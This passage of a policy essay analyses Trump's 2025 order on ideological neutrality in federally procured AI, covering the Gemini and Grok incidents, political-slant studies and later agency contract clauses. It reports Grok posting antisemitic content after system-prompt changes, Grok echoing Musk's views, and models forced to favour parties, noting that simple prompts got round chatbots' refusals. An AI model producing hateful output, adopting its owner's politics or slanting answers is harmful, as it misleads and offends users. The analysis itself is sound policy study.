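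The exception for visible judgments creates a difficulty here. Gemini's reply included an ideological reason for the refusal, so the user could see the judgment, but it would be absurd if this made the refusal acceptable. Defenders can reasonably answer that the exception covers only judgments a user can learn about in advance, and that a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what its developer did. The order contains neither qualification, but a sensible official would apply both.

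### The misgendering answer

In the third incident, an X user asked Gemini whether it would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Misgendering someone means referring to them as a gender they do not identify with. Gemini's answer began with "No". Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* reports that the answer then called the question "a complex one" with "no easy answer". That part makes the reply more muddled than dogmatic, but Trump's summary omits it.

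Musk called the answer extremely alarming. Daily Dot (2024) then reported that his own chatbot, Grok, which he promotes as an anti-woke alternative, had given a user almost the same reply: "It's never acceptable to intentionally misgender someone." Grok gave other users more nuanced answers that still opposed misgendering. ChatGPT had failed a similar puzzle the year before, when it would not allow a racial slur even to prevent a nuclear war.

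Musk's company is unlikely to have built this view into Grok on purpose. More likely, the models had learned that certain words are forbidden and applied that lesson where it made no sense. Grok had told some users to contact OpenAI, so it may also have learned from ChatGPT's output. Either way, the answer is poor evidence that a developer had imposed a conclusion about gender.

The encoding ban would therefore be unlikely to cover the answer. The truth-seeking principle doesn't fit either, because the user asked a moral question, not a factual one. That leaves the manipulation ban, where the DEI example could well decide the result. An official would otherwise see a foolish answer to a silly question, but the example, together with a purpose section in which Trump cites this answer as a product of DEI, gives the official a ready reason to call it a dogma. The defence gives a reason to think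 such an answer is bad, but no reason to put it under a rule against imposed conclusions.

### Grok's two failures in July 2025

Grok's best-known failure, its antisemitic posts, came about two weeks before Trump signed the order. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were "well substantiated". According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the posts appeared to stem from that update, and xAI removed the line on 8 July.

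xAI later gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company blamed a software change late on 7 July, which mistakenly restored discarded instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers ran experiments to find which lines had caused the trouble. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Together they led Grok to echo extremists who were already posting in a thread.

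On this account, xAI's mistake looks a lot like Google's. Each company wrote a broad instruction with some political colouring and got results that it says it never wanted. Neither had told its model to produce them, whether it was Grok praising Hitler or Gemini painting a Black George Washington. The encoding ban is even-handed in this respect, because an official has to treat the two companies alike whether "intentionally" covers the foreseeable results of an instruction or only the results the developer intended.

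Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI's instructions were publicly available. If publishing a system prompt is enough disclosure, xAI would have complied with respect to the weekend instruction, even while Grok was invoking Hitler. If the lines that xAI later blamed really did return by accident, the published prompt presumably didn't include them, so even someone who read it carefully would have had no warning.

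The manipulation ban would apply to Nazi propaganda whether or not the order mentioned DEI, because officials don't need an example to recognise Nazism as an ideological dogma.

The next failure is less shocking but a harder test of neutrality. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that when xAI launched Grok 4 that month, the model sided with what Musk "might have said on a topic". xAI changed the system prompt so that Grok would rely on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, but kept an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

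A rule against imposed conclusions ought to prevent a model from adopting its owner's politics. But xAI treated this behaviour as a fault and corrected it, so the encoding ban would not cover it unless an official could show that someone had intended it. The manipulation ban might apply, but only if the official considered Musk's opinions a dogma. An official whose only example of dogma is DEI would more easily recognise it in a chatbot that echoed a progressive owner than in one that echoed Musk, a prominent opponent of "woke" ideas.

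### A ban without the word "intentionally"

These cases repeatedly raise the manipulation ban, which doesn't require intent. When a drafter includes a word in one sentence but omits it from a neighbouring one, lawyers usually assume the difference matters. On that assumption, a model could breach the order even if its developer had imposed no conclusions on it.

Defenders have two replies based on the order's text. First, "manipulate" suggests a purpose. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is faulty, but we wouldn't say it manipulates the temperature. Second, Section 3 directs agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which implies that both bans concern how the developer behaved. Both arguments are reasonable, but Section 4 requires contracts to include a term that "the procured LLM" must comply, and that wording concerns the product. The manipulation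 ban would also add very little to the encoding ban if it covered only what developers do on purpose.

In practice, OMB has agencies judge outputs. Vought requires them to have a process for employees to report "outputs that violate" the principles. An employee who asks about mortgage lending and gets a lecture on systemic racism can file a report, but neither the employee nor the agency will know whether the lecture came from a system prompt, a rater's preferences or web pages in the training data.

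The guidance gives vendors some protection by tying termination to cases where the vendor "refuses to take corrective action", so an accidental slant does not end a contract at once. A defender could say that intent enters at this stage, because a vendor that knows about a slant and keeps it has chosen it. But this defence does not cover a vendor that disagrees that the answer was slanted. Such a vendor could lose its contract for rejecting an official's view of what neutrality requires, even though nobody has shown that it imposed anything.

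### Slants that nobody chose

If every breach did require intent, the rule would have a different weakness, because it would leave most slant alone. Experts cited by Michigan Public (2025) say that a chatbot's left-of-centre answers often depend on how the user frames the question or which part of the internet the system is summarising. Ceron and colleagues' work on training data also suggests that models inherit much of their slant from it. Rozenshtein accepts that a base model has a worldview because the people who wrote its training text had one, and he doubts that a developer could easily remove DEI from the model or add it.

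A strict intent test would also discourage developers from finding and correcting political slant in their models. Correcting a slant is an intentional choice about political content, which the developer would have to defend, while a developer that never measured its model's politics would be safe.

Defenders can partly answer this. The encoding ban covers partisan or ideological judgments, not every deliberate change. A developer that stops a model from inventing crime statistics, or makes it write equally good speeches for both parties, has changed the model on purpose without adding ideology. The answer works where there is a fact to get right or an obvious form of equal treatment.

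It works less well for the pictures Google was trying to fix. Brookings (2024) observes that attempts to correct stereotypes in image generators have backfired, either failing to produce diverse subjects or including diversity where it was inappropriate. A generator has a slant whether or not its developer adjusts it, but only a developer that made an adjustment has records that an official could cite as evidence of intentional encoding.

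Grok provides an example in text. In the discussion with Frazier and colleagues, DiResta says Grok was quite good at checking facts before the July changes, which was one reason Musk became angry with it. It told users, for instance, that humans play a role in climate change. Musk decided that its training was bad and that it relied too much on certain sources. By DiResta's account, its answers on prominent topics have since shifted significantly. She describes this as adding a bias, though Musk would say it removed one.

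Musk found it hard to correct what the model had inherited from its training data. In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model to be much better. Deciding which training text is garbage is an intentional choice with political effects.

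The developer's intent cannot settle who is right, because Musk acted intentionally on either description. An official would have to decide which sources deserve trust. The truth-seeking principle can help on climate, since scientific inquiry supports Grok's original answer. It helps much less on abortion or affirmative action, where people disagree about values as well as facts, and the imposed-conclusions reading provides no substitute for it.

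### Rufo's reading of the order

The strongest evidence against the narrow reading comes from Chris Rufo, whom Sacks, one of the order's drafters, consulted on how to define "woke". Rufo described his part in the order in City Journal, a magazine published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

Rufo starts from much the same point as the defence, writing that AI companies "deliberately select the values" that shape their chatbots' replies. But he adds that "the choice of values is inevitable" and that the only question is which values programmers will select. If so, every developer intentionally encodes judgments of some kind, and the encoding ban needs a way to distinguish ideological values from acceptable ones.

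Rufo finds a test of outcomes in the order's purpose section. After saying that the government will buy only neutral and truth-seeking software, he writes "In other words" and quotes Trump's list of what DEI includes, including the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory". He says the companies to avoid are those whose models "will result in" such things. Rufo uses the list to define neutrality, while Rozenshtein treats it as rhetoric that the operative sections keep out of the rule.

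The two readings give opposite answers about Anthropic, which has published a "constitution" setting out the values it wants its models to have. On Chilson's reading, publishing the document makes Anthropic compliant, whatever it contains. Rufo objects that the document contains ideas from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from critical race theory, and on his reading it is evidence against the company.

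Rufo's essay has no legal force, and the operative text supports Chilson's reading. Defenders can fairly say that an adviser's opinion cannot turn a statement of purpose into a duty, which answers the complaint about "incorporation of concepts" as far as the wording goes. But it doesn't settle which reading a contracting officer should follow. Sacks's announcement that Rufo had helped define "woke", and that "now it's law", would lead the officer towards Rufo's. A drafter who wanted only the rule that Chilson describes could have written the encoding ban and nothing else.

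## Does the measured slant of AI models justify naming one side?

Defenders of the order can admit that Trump's drafters chose "such as DEI" deliberately and still argue that the phrase belongs there. If language models lean left, a left-wing ideology is the obvious example to give. On this view, the order describes a real problem, and the imbalance is in the models rather than in the order's wording.

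This defence usually treats three claims as one: that models lean left, that developers made them lean left on purpose, and that DEI is the cause. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most of the research addresses only the first. Researchers call this lean "slant", meaning a measured tendency to favour one political side.

### How often models argue only for the left

In the best-known recent test, from June 2026, the Washington Post put 30 political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 40%. Claude gave both sides in the other 57% of its answers, and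 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

These figures depend heavily on how the Post asked. It told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed these restrictions in stages:

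| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For the last row, the essay's author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excluded, for example, the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Post had counted "no" as the left-leaning answer, though most Republicans would presumably also say no.

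The author objects that almost nobody asks political questions with a 30-word limit. That is a fair criticism of the Post's test as a measure of ordinary use, but it matters less for government. An agency that builds a public chatbot may well want short answers in plain English, and could unintentionally get the more one-sided behaviour.

A response can mention both sides and still favour one. To check for this, the author had two newer models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, score the answers again. They rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's responses at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude's responses as taking no side and 15.8% as centre-left. So the Post's instructions account for most of the 80% figure, but not for the direction of the lean.

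A still more restrictive instruction produced starker results, with two models leaning in opposite directions. Before the 2026 midterm elections, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh, a Cornell professor, asked the models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and forbade them to hedge. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers, while Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92%. Parikh used the models' interface for software developers. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to choose when he asked the same question, though he said that simple prompts could get round the refusal.

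Ordinary users of ChatGPT rarely see anything like this. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a preliminary Princeton study in which 160 Americans asked election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the vote. Two of the 576 answers about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was switched on, its answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. The shift is small, but a single slant score for ChatGPT leaves it out, and an official testing a fresh account would miss it.

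Grok, a prominent model, favours Republicans when a user forces it to pick. That complicates the defence of naming one side, because Trump's order will apply to whatever models agencies buy next year. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* had already found, using political quizzes on seven chatbots, that Grok was the one clear case of a chatbot shifting with politics in Washington. Most models do lean left, but that describes products their developers keep changing.

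### How Americans rate the answers

The Post's staff decided for themselves what counted as a left-leaning argument, whereas Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, left that decision to the public. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

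On 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly all of the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in those of seven. This agreement is the best evidence that the slant isn't just conservative suspicion. But the size of the slant varied a lot between models. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, respondents saw OpenAI's o3 as leaning left on 27 topics and neutral on three, and one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as neutral on 21, left-leaning on six and right-leaning on three.

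In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round from late summer 2025, in which every major model except Gemini again came out noticeably left-leaning. Grok leaned furthest left, a year before it was picking Republicans in Parikh's tests. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted, which gives any government a decent reason to want neutral models.

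Perception is a weak measure of slant when voters are wrong about a fact, because an accurate answer may look slanted to them. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree. Their result is therefore more trustworthy on those questions, but we can learn little from it about answers on climate or vaccines, where the order's truth-seeking principle matters most.

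### Testing with paired prompts

In OMB's guidance, Vought lists tests with prompt pairs among the extra items that agencies may request, so no vendor has to run one unless an agency asks. Anthropic has published the most detailed version, which works like this:

1. The tester picks a disputed topic and a task, such as voter identification and a persuasive essay.
2. The tester writes two requests that differ only in the side they take. One might ask for an essay in favour of requiring photo identification at the polls, the other for an essay against.
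3. The model answers each request separately, without seeing the other one.
4. A grader, usually another language model, compares the two answers. It looks for similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and also records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges the opposing view.
5. The tester repeats this over many topics and reports the share of pairs that the model handled evenly.

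Suppose the model writes three full paragraphs in favour of photo identification and four bullet points against it. Either answer might look acceptable alone, but a grader who compares them can see that the model argued one side more fully, without having to decide whether photo identification is a good policy.

Anthropic tested six models in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four negligible and cautions that it could not configure all the models identically.

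These scores are compatible with the studies that found a left slant, because they measure something different. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still oppose the death penalty when asked directly. Llama 4's headline score of 66% means that it treated about a third of the pairs unevenly, but we can't tell from the score which side got the worse essays. A defender therefore cannot use it as evidence that models favour the left.

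The tester also has to decide which opposing requests to treat as equivalent. Essays for and against photo identification are easy to pair. Essays claiming that vaccines do and do not cause autism can be requested in the same way, but a model that made both equally convincing would mislead some readers.

A model's score depends partly on which model grades it. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains why GPT-5 and Claude sometimes disagreed as graders, most of all about Llama 4. When one answer in a pair only remarked that the issue was complex, GPT-5 would pass the pair, while Claude would fail it for not doing the task. Still, the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

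Agreement between models is reassuring only if they don't share a bias. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classify neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" material but only 2.0% of "Far Right" material. A grader with these biases could report a left slant in a balanced answer, or miss a right slant in another.

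OpenAI's test is different. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's view;
- offering political opinions as the model's own;
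- covering only one side;
- refusing without good reason.

The worst score for an older model was 0.138, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of its predecessors. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

Charged liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. That fits with a left lean, since one of the faults measured is echoing the user. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes recipes and computer code, so the figure mostly reflects how rarely people ask about politics.

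Both companies tested their own products with their own graders, and both have since released newer models. Hall, who discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, praises the two studies but argues that the public won't trust companies to grade themselves. He also reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

### Slant relative to what?

Every slant score compares a model with a position that the tester treats as neutral. Some testers state that position, while others leave it implicit in the scoring instructions. The choice of position can determine the result.

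Suppose a country's two parties, the Left Party and the Right Party, disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. A model sides with the Left Party on 60 of them and the Right Party on 40. The median voter, who stands in the middle of public opinion, agrees with the model on every question. Experts agree with the model on 90 questions and side with the Left Party against it on the other ten.

| Reference point (invented figures) | Left Party answers expected from a neutral model | Left Party answers the model gave | The model looks |
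|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of the parties | 50 | 60 | left-leaning |
| The median voter | 60 | 60 | centred |
| Expert consensus | 70 | 60 | right-leaning |

The 100 answers are the same in each row. Other questions could reverse the order, since experts are sometimes to the right of voters. For example, many economists are more sceptical of rent control than the public is.

Real results show the same problem. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which, as The Decoder notes, a majority of Americans have supported for decades. Those answers lean left of the median voter. On the question about conquering territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Gemini looks balanced if the aim is an argument for each side, but a flat "no" would have been closer to what most voters think.

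What counts as left-wing also depends on the country. A model that defends publicly funded health care sounds left-wing in Texas but unremarkable in Stockholm. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues around Sweden's election. The researchers compared the texts with the Swedish parties' positions and found that the models favoured no single party and usually landed near the middle, except for Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. The writing tasks differed from those in the American studies, so geography may not fully explain the difference in results.

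Trump's order does not name a reference point for measuring slant, and its two principles suggest different ones. The word "nonpartisan" in the neutrality principle suggests treating the parties equally, while "scientific inquiry" in the truth-seeking principle suggests following the evidence, wherever the parties stand. A model that reports the evidence of harm from tariffs now sounds anti-Trump, though many Republicans cited the same evidence before he took over the party. An official could mark that answer as truthful under Section 3(a) and slanted under Section 3(b).

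An official also can't solve this problem by demanding balance everywhere. Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide.

### Did developers cause the lean on purpose?

The studies support the claim that most major models lean somewhat left of the American public on American policy questions, though usually less when they can answer at length. The studies provide much less evidence that developers intended this.

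Conservatives who suspect deliberate bias often point to the people in charge. Fox News reports that media watchdogs have noted close ties between leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic and the Democratic Party. Those ties might be a motive, but they don't show that anyone acted on it, and both companies say they train their models to be even-handed. The results for Arya and Grok also count against deliberate bias. Gab and xAI wanted chatbots that were conservative or at least "anti-woke", but in the Post's test both chatbots still argued for the left more often than for the right. A slant that appears even when the developer wants the opposite probably comes from something the developers share, such as the training text.

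Work on base models is consistent with this. David Rozado, who has tested the politics of many models, found that base models' descriptions of public figures lean the same way as those of finished chatbots, but less strongly. This fits with Ceron and colleagues' finding that political text in training data is mostly left-leaning. But if finished chatbots lean further than base models, post-training probably adds to the slant, whether or not developers intend it to.

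*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* lists several ways a left lean could arise by accident. Developers reward models for relying on scientific journals and mainstream newspapers, being agreeable and avoiding harm, traits Americans associate somewhat more with the left. Developers also build one model for users worldwide, and most of their staff live in a liberal part of California, where a left-leaning answer may look like common sense. It also cites Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that rewarding a model for truthfulness alone tends to produce a modest left lean. These explanations are plausible, but apart from that experiment they are mostly informed guesses.

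Developers still bear some responsibility if they leave a known slant alone, because they have an easy remedy. Westwood and his co-authors found that telling a model to take a neutral stance made its answers seem less slanted, and that users trusted those answers more.

The most suggestive sign of deliberate steering in the Post's test is Grok's answer on transgender rights. It departed from Grok's usual pattern by being exclusively right-leaning, and it matched Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that someone at xAI intervened on that topic. One answer can't prove this, but the test produced no comparable evidence of a developer steering a model to the left.

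### Is DEI the cause?

The order needs this claim most, because DEI is what it names, and the evidence for it is the weakest of all.

The slant extends beyond questions about race and sex, where it should be concentrated if DEI were behind it. GPT-5.5's answers favored higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, in which the government pays for everyone's care. In the Westwood study, o3 leaned left on 27 of the 30 topics. Some of those topics, such as transgender rights, are close to what Trump calls DEI, but diversity policies don't explain a left slant across a list that also included school vouchers, gun control, tariffs and whether Russia is an ally.

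One finding gives some support to the case for naming one side. Sakhawat and colleagues report that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, score markedly higher on cultural progressivism than open ones. This shows that slant varies by dimension, and a cultural lean is closer to the order's complaint than an economic one. But it doesn't show that DEI is the source, since closed and open models differ in many other ways.

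The LessWrong essay suggests that the slant could come from training models against bigotry. Developers do this intensively because a chatbot that praises Hitler is a commercial disaster. In internet text, racist abuse often appears next to praise for Trump and links to mainstream conservative sites, so a model that learns to avoid the abuse may also learn to avoid ordinary conservative opinions. A supporter of the order could reasonably call this a side effect of DEI, though a company with no commitment to DEI would have the same commercial reason to train against bigotry. Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of one base model, only one of them against bigotry, and comparing their answers to questions about tariffs and taxes.

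Critics such as EFF (2025) argue the opposite, that efforts to reduce errors caused by bias make models more accurate. This is true of the hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, but not of Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers. The effect of DEI on accuracy depends on what the developer did, so neither side can settle the matter with a general claim about DEI.

Naming DEI in the order would be fair if DEI caused the slant that worries the government. Research has found some slant in AI models, mostly to the left, but hasn't shown that DEI caused it. "Left-leaning slant" would have described the measurements better than "DEI".

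Even that wording would have been unnecessary. If most speeding drivers are young men, a speed limit will catch mostly young men without naming them. Likewise, a rule against slant in either direction would mainly affect left-leaning models as long as most models lean left. The order's defenders can therefore cite measured slant to justify its lopsided effects, but not its lopsided wording.

### Can anyone measure neutrality?

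All of this assumes that the measurements of slant are valid. The Center for Democracy and Technology argues in "Anti-Woke AI is a Technical Mirage" that neutrality cannot be measured. If the Center is right, neither the order's defenders nor its critics can cite slant scores as evidence, and agencies have no sound way to enforce the neutrality principle.

A model's measured slant depends on how the test is designed. GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from 80% to 15.8% when one person changed the instructions and dropped some questions. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it, and Hall agrees that contested political questions have no ground truth for judging whether an answer is unbiased. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to measure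 ideological bias without relying on subjective human ratings. Even with this method, somebody still has to decide which answers count as left or right.

A measurement of slant can still be useful without a true zero. A luggage scale that hasn't been set to zero gives the wrong weight for every suitcase, but it still shows which of two is heavier. Hall makes much the same case for comparing the relative slant of different answers, as researchers already do with newspapers. Gemini ranked as the most balanced model, or close to it, in the Post's test, both rounds of public ratings and Anthropic's paired prompts. Those tests used different questions, graders and reference points, so their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic's test also found Llama 4 far less balanced than the other models, and a buyer would want to know that even without a definition of perfect neutrality.

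Relative measurements are enough for some agency decisions. An agency choosing between two models could run the same paired prompts on both and prefer the more even-handed one. Ending a contract for breach is harder, because the agency has to say that the model is too slanted and by what standard. A vendor that scored 89% could fairly ask what the pass mark was and who set it, and would struggle to contest the answer if the agency kept its test questions secret.

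## What happened to the DEI example when agencies wrote contract terms?

The order binds federal agencies, but a vendor's duties come from its contract. A company that sells models to the government therefore has to treat DEI as the leading example of dogma only if its contract requires it, and most of the terms officials have written since July 2025 don't mention DEI.

### How the wording changed

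Vought removed the DEI example in the first text implementing the order, OMB's December 2025 guidance. He presents the two principles as the order's own and cites Section 3, but his version of the manipulation ban ends at "ideological dogmas", without an ellipsis or explanation. He kept the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see.

Three months later, the General Services Administration (GSA) put the example back. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that GSA issued a draft contract clause on 6 March 2026 in connection with an update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), bars AI systems from manipulating responses in favour of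 "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It also drops the exception and applies to AI systems in general, whereas the order covers only language models.

The Energy Department wrote its own contract terms in *Acquisition Letter 2026-05* (2026), sent to contracting officers on 8 May. The letter defines neutrality much as OMB does, including the exception. But the attached clause, the part that binds contractors, sets a different test. A model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour.

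GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, after industry objected. Two law firms compared the drafts, Venable in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) and Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and both note that the revision dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The Pentagon's guidance of 20 October consists largely of templates. MeriTalk's summary of the templates' neutrality rule doesn't mention DEI, and Harper reports that each part of the department may tailor the language.

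| Text | What a model must not favour | Exception for judgments that users request or can see |
|---|---|---|
| The order, July 2025 | "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Both |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | "ideological dogmas" | Both |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Neither |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" | Requests only |
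| GSA draft, June 2026, as quoted by Venable | "ideological dogmas" | Neither |
| Pentagon guidance, October 2026, as summarised by MeriTalk | "ideological positions" | Not mentioned |

The Energy Department's wording is the most even-handed, because it also covers hostility to an idea. If a model disparaged diversity programmes whenever a user asked about hiring, an official might struggle to name the dogma it was favouring, but it would clearly be disfavouring a viewpoint. Elsewhere in the letter, the department cites the government's "obligation to serve all citizens equitably", and its clause makes contractors test for demographic bias as well as ideological bias. Someone who had read only the purpose section of Trump's order would not expect either.

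A different problem is that "any viewpoint" includes the belief that vaccines cause autism, which a truthful model has to disadvantage. The contractor would need to rely on the clause's separate truth-seeking terms to defend the model's answer. The department has also put off guidance on its management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the national laboratories.

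### What the omission shows

The rule works without the DEI example. An official who discovers that a vendor has secretly told its model to recommend diversity targets, or to recommend against them, can act on the words "ideological dogmas" alone. That supports the defenders' claim that the rule was never limited to DEI. It also makes the example harder to justify, since three sets of officials wrote a usable rule without it.

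The omission would also matter in a dispute. A vendor accused of favouring DEI under the June wording could point out that its contract doesn't mention DEI, and the government would have to explain why the disputed answer was dogma. Under the March wording, the government could have relied on the contract for much of that explanation.

But the omission is poor evidence that the administration changed its mind. Vought has no power to amend an executive order, and he cites the original. If OMB had decided in December to drop the example, GSA would probably not have spelled it out in March. GSA removed it in June, after the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others had attacked the phrase. GSA may have accepted their argument, or it may just have wanted a less controversial clause.

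The phrase also remains in the order, and a contracting officer who is unsure what counts as a dogma is likely to look there. Contract terms that don't mention DEI are more neutrally worded than the order, but an official can still use the order's example to interpret them.

### The missing exception

GSA also dropped the exception for judgments that are readily accessible to the user, and this change may matter more to vendors. Neil Chilson called the order a light touch because he read it as requiring developers only to disclose how they guide a model, a reading that relies on the exception.

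GSA's June draft bars contractors from intentionally introducing or embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Venable quotes the draft's list of methods, which includes "training data selection, fine-tuning", system prompts and retrieval references (documents a system looks up before it answers).

A user who asks for a speech in favour of affirmative action should still get one, because the judgment comes from the user, not the contractor. A company that published a socialist system prompt could argue under the order that its slant was readily accessible, but under GSA's sentence the published prompt would mainly be evidence of how the company had embedded its judgment.

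GSA's list of methods also settles whether the ban covers the choice of training text, which the order leaves open. Alan Rozenshtein took the order's word "intentionally" to mean that the ban doesn't cover values a model absorbs from its pre-training text. GSA's wording still wouldn't cover a slant that nobody chose, but it would cover deliberate choices about which text to use. The ban would apply to Elon Musk if he removed sources from Grok's training data because he disliked their politics, and to a rival who removed conservative sites for the same reason.

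In its June draft, GSA removed the most openly political words but made the contractor's duty harder to meet. In March, GSA asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. In June, it wrote that a contractor "must ensure" that the model follows them, as quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

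### Who decides whether a model complies

The main decision-maker is the contracting officer, the federal employee who can sign, manage and end a contract. Before buying a model, the agency asks for the documents on OMB's minimum list, and for more if it thinks the intended use requires them. Vought suggests that public-facing models may need extra documentation. He also notes that neutrality will probably matter less than truthfulness in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. An agency may use the vendors' disclosures to choose between competing offers if it announces this in advance.

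After the purchase, employees can report an AI answer as a suspected violation. Contractors may also have to report themselves, since GSA's June draft gives them 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of any known breach of the clause. A vendor whose own tests reveal a slant would have to decide quickly whether it counts as a breach, with no definition to guide it.

Under the March draft, GSA could also test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, including for "unsolicited ideological content". The contractor had to supply the tools for running the tests, but GSA did not have to reveal the questions, data or method. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, reports that the June draft still lets GSA withhold this information unless the government takes adverse action.

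The Energy Department gives contractors more of the work and more information. Contractors run the evaluations themselves, using test suites the government defines or approves, and include paired prompts where feasible. They must recheck the model every year unless the government sets another schedule.

If an official concludes that a model has failed, the agency usually sends the contractor a written notice. The Pentagon's 15 business days start from that notice. The Energy Department's clause requires a corrective plan by a deadline set in the notice or contract. If the contractor doesn't fix the problem, the department may withhold payment for affected work, suspend some of the system's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or end the contract. A bad evaluation can keep a company from winning future work, because agencies consider past performance when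 they award contracts.

GSA's March draft was harsher than its June draft. It let the government suspend a system until officials were satisfied. If a contract ended because the contractor breached the principles, the contractor owed decommissioning costs, with no guaranteed chance to correct the fault first. Under the June draft, as Crowell & Moring explain, a contractor owes these costs only if it fails to correct the fault after a specific written notice. The government must also disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding.

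### How neutral wording could lead to one-sided enforcement

The weakness of these procedures is that someone still has to decide what counts as a dogma. Suppose an employee at a labour agency asks a model why women earn less than men on average, and the model describes research on occupations, working hours, motherhood and discrimination, adding that economists disagree about how much each contributes.

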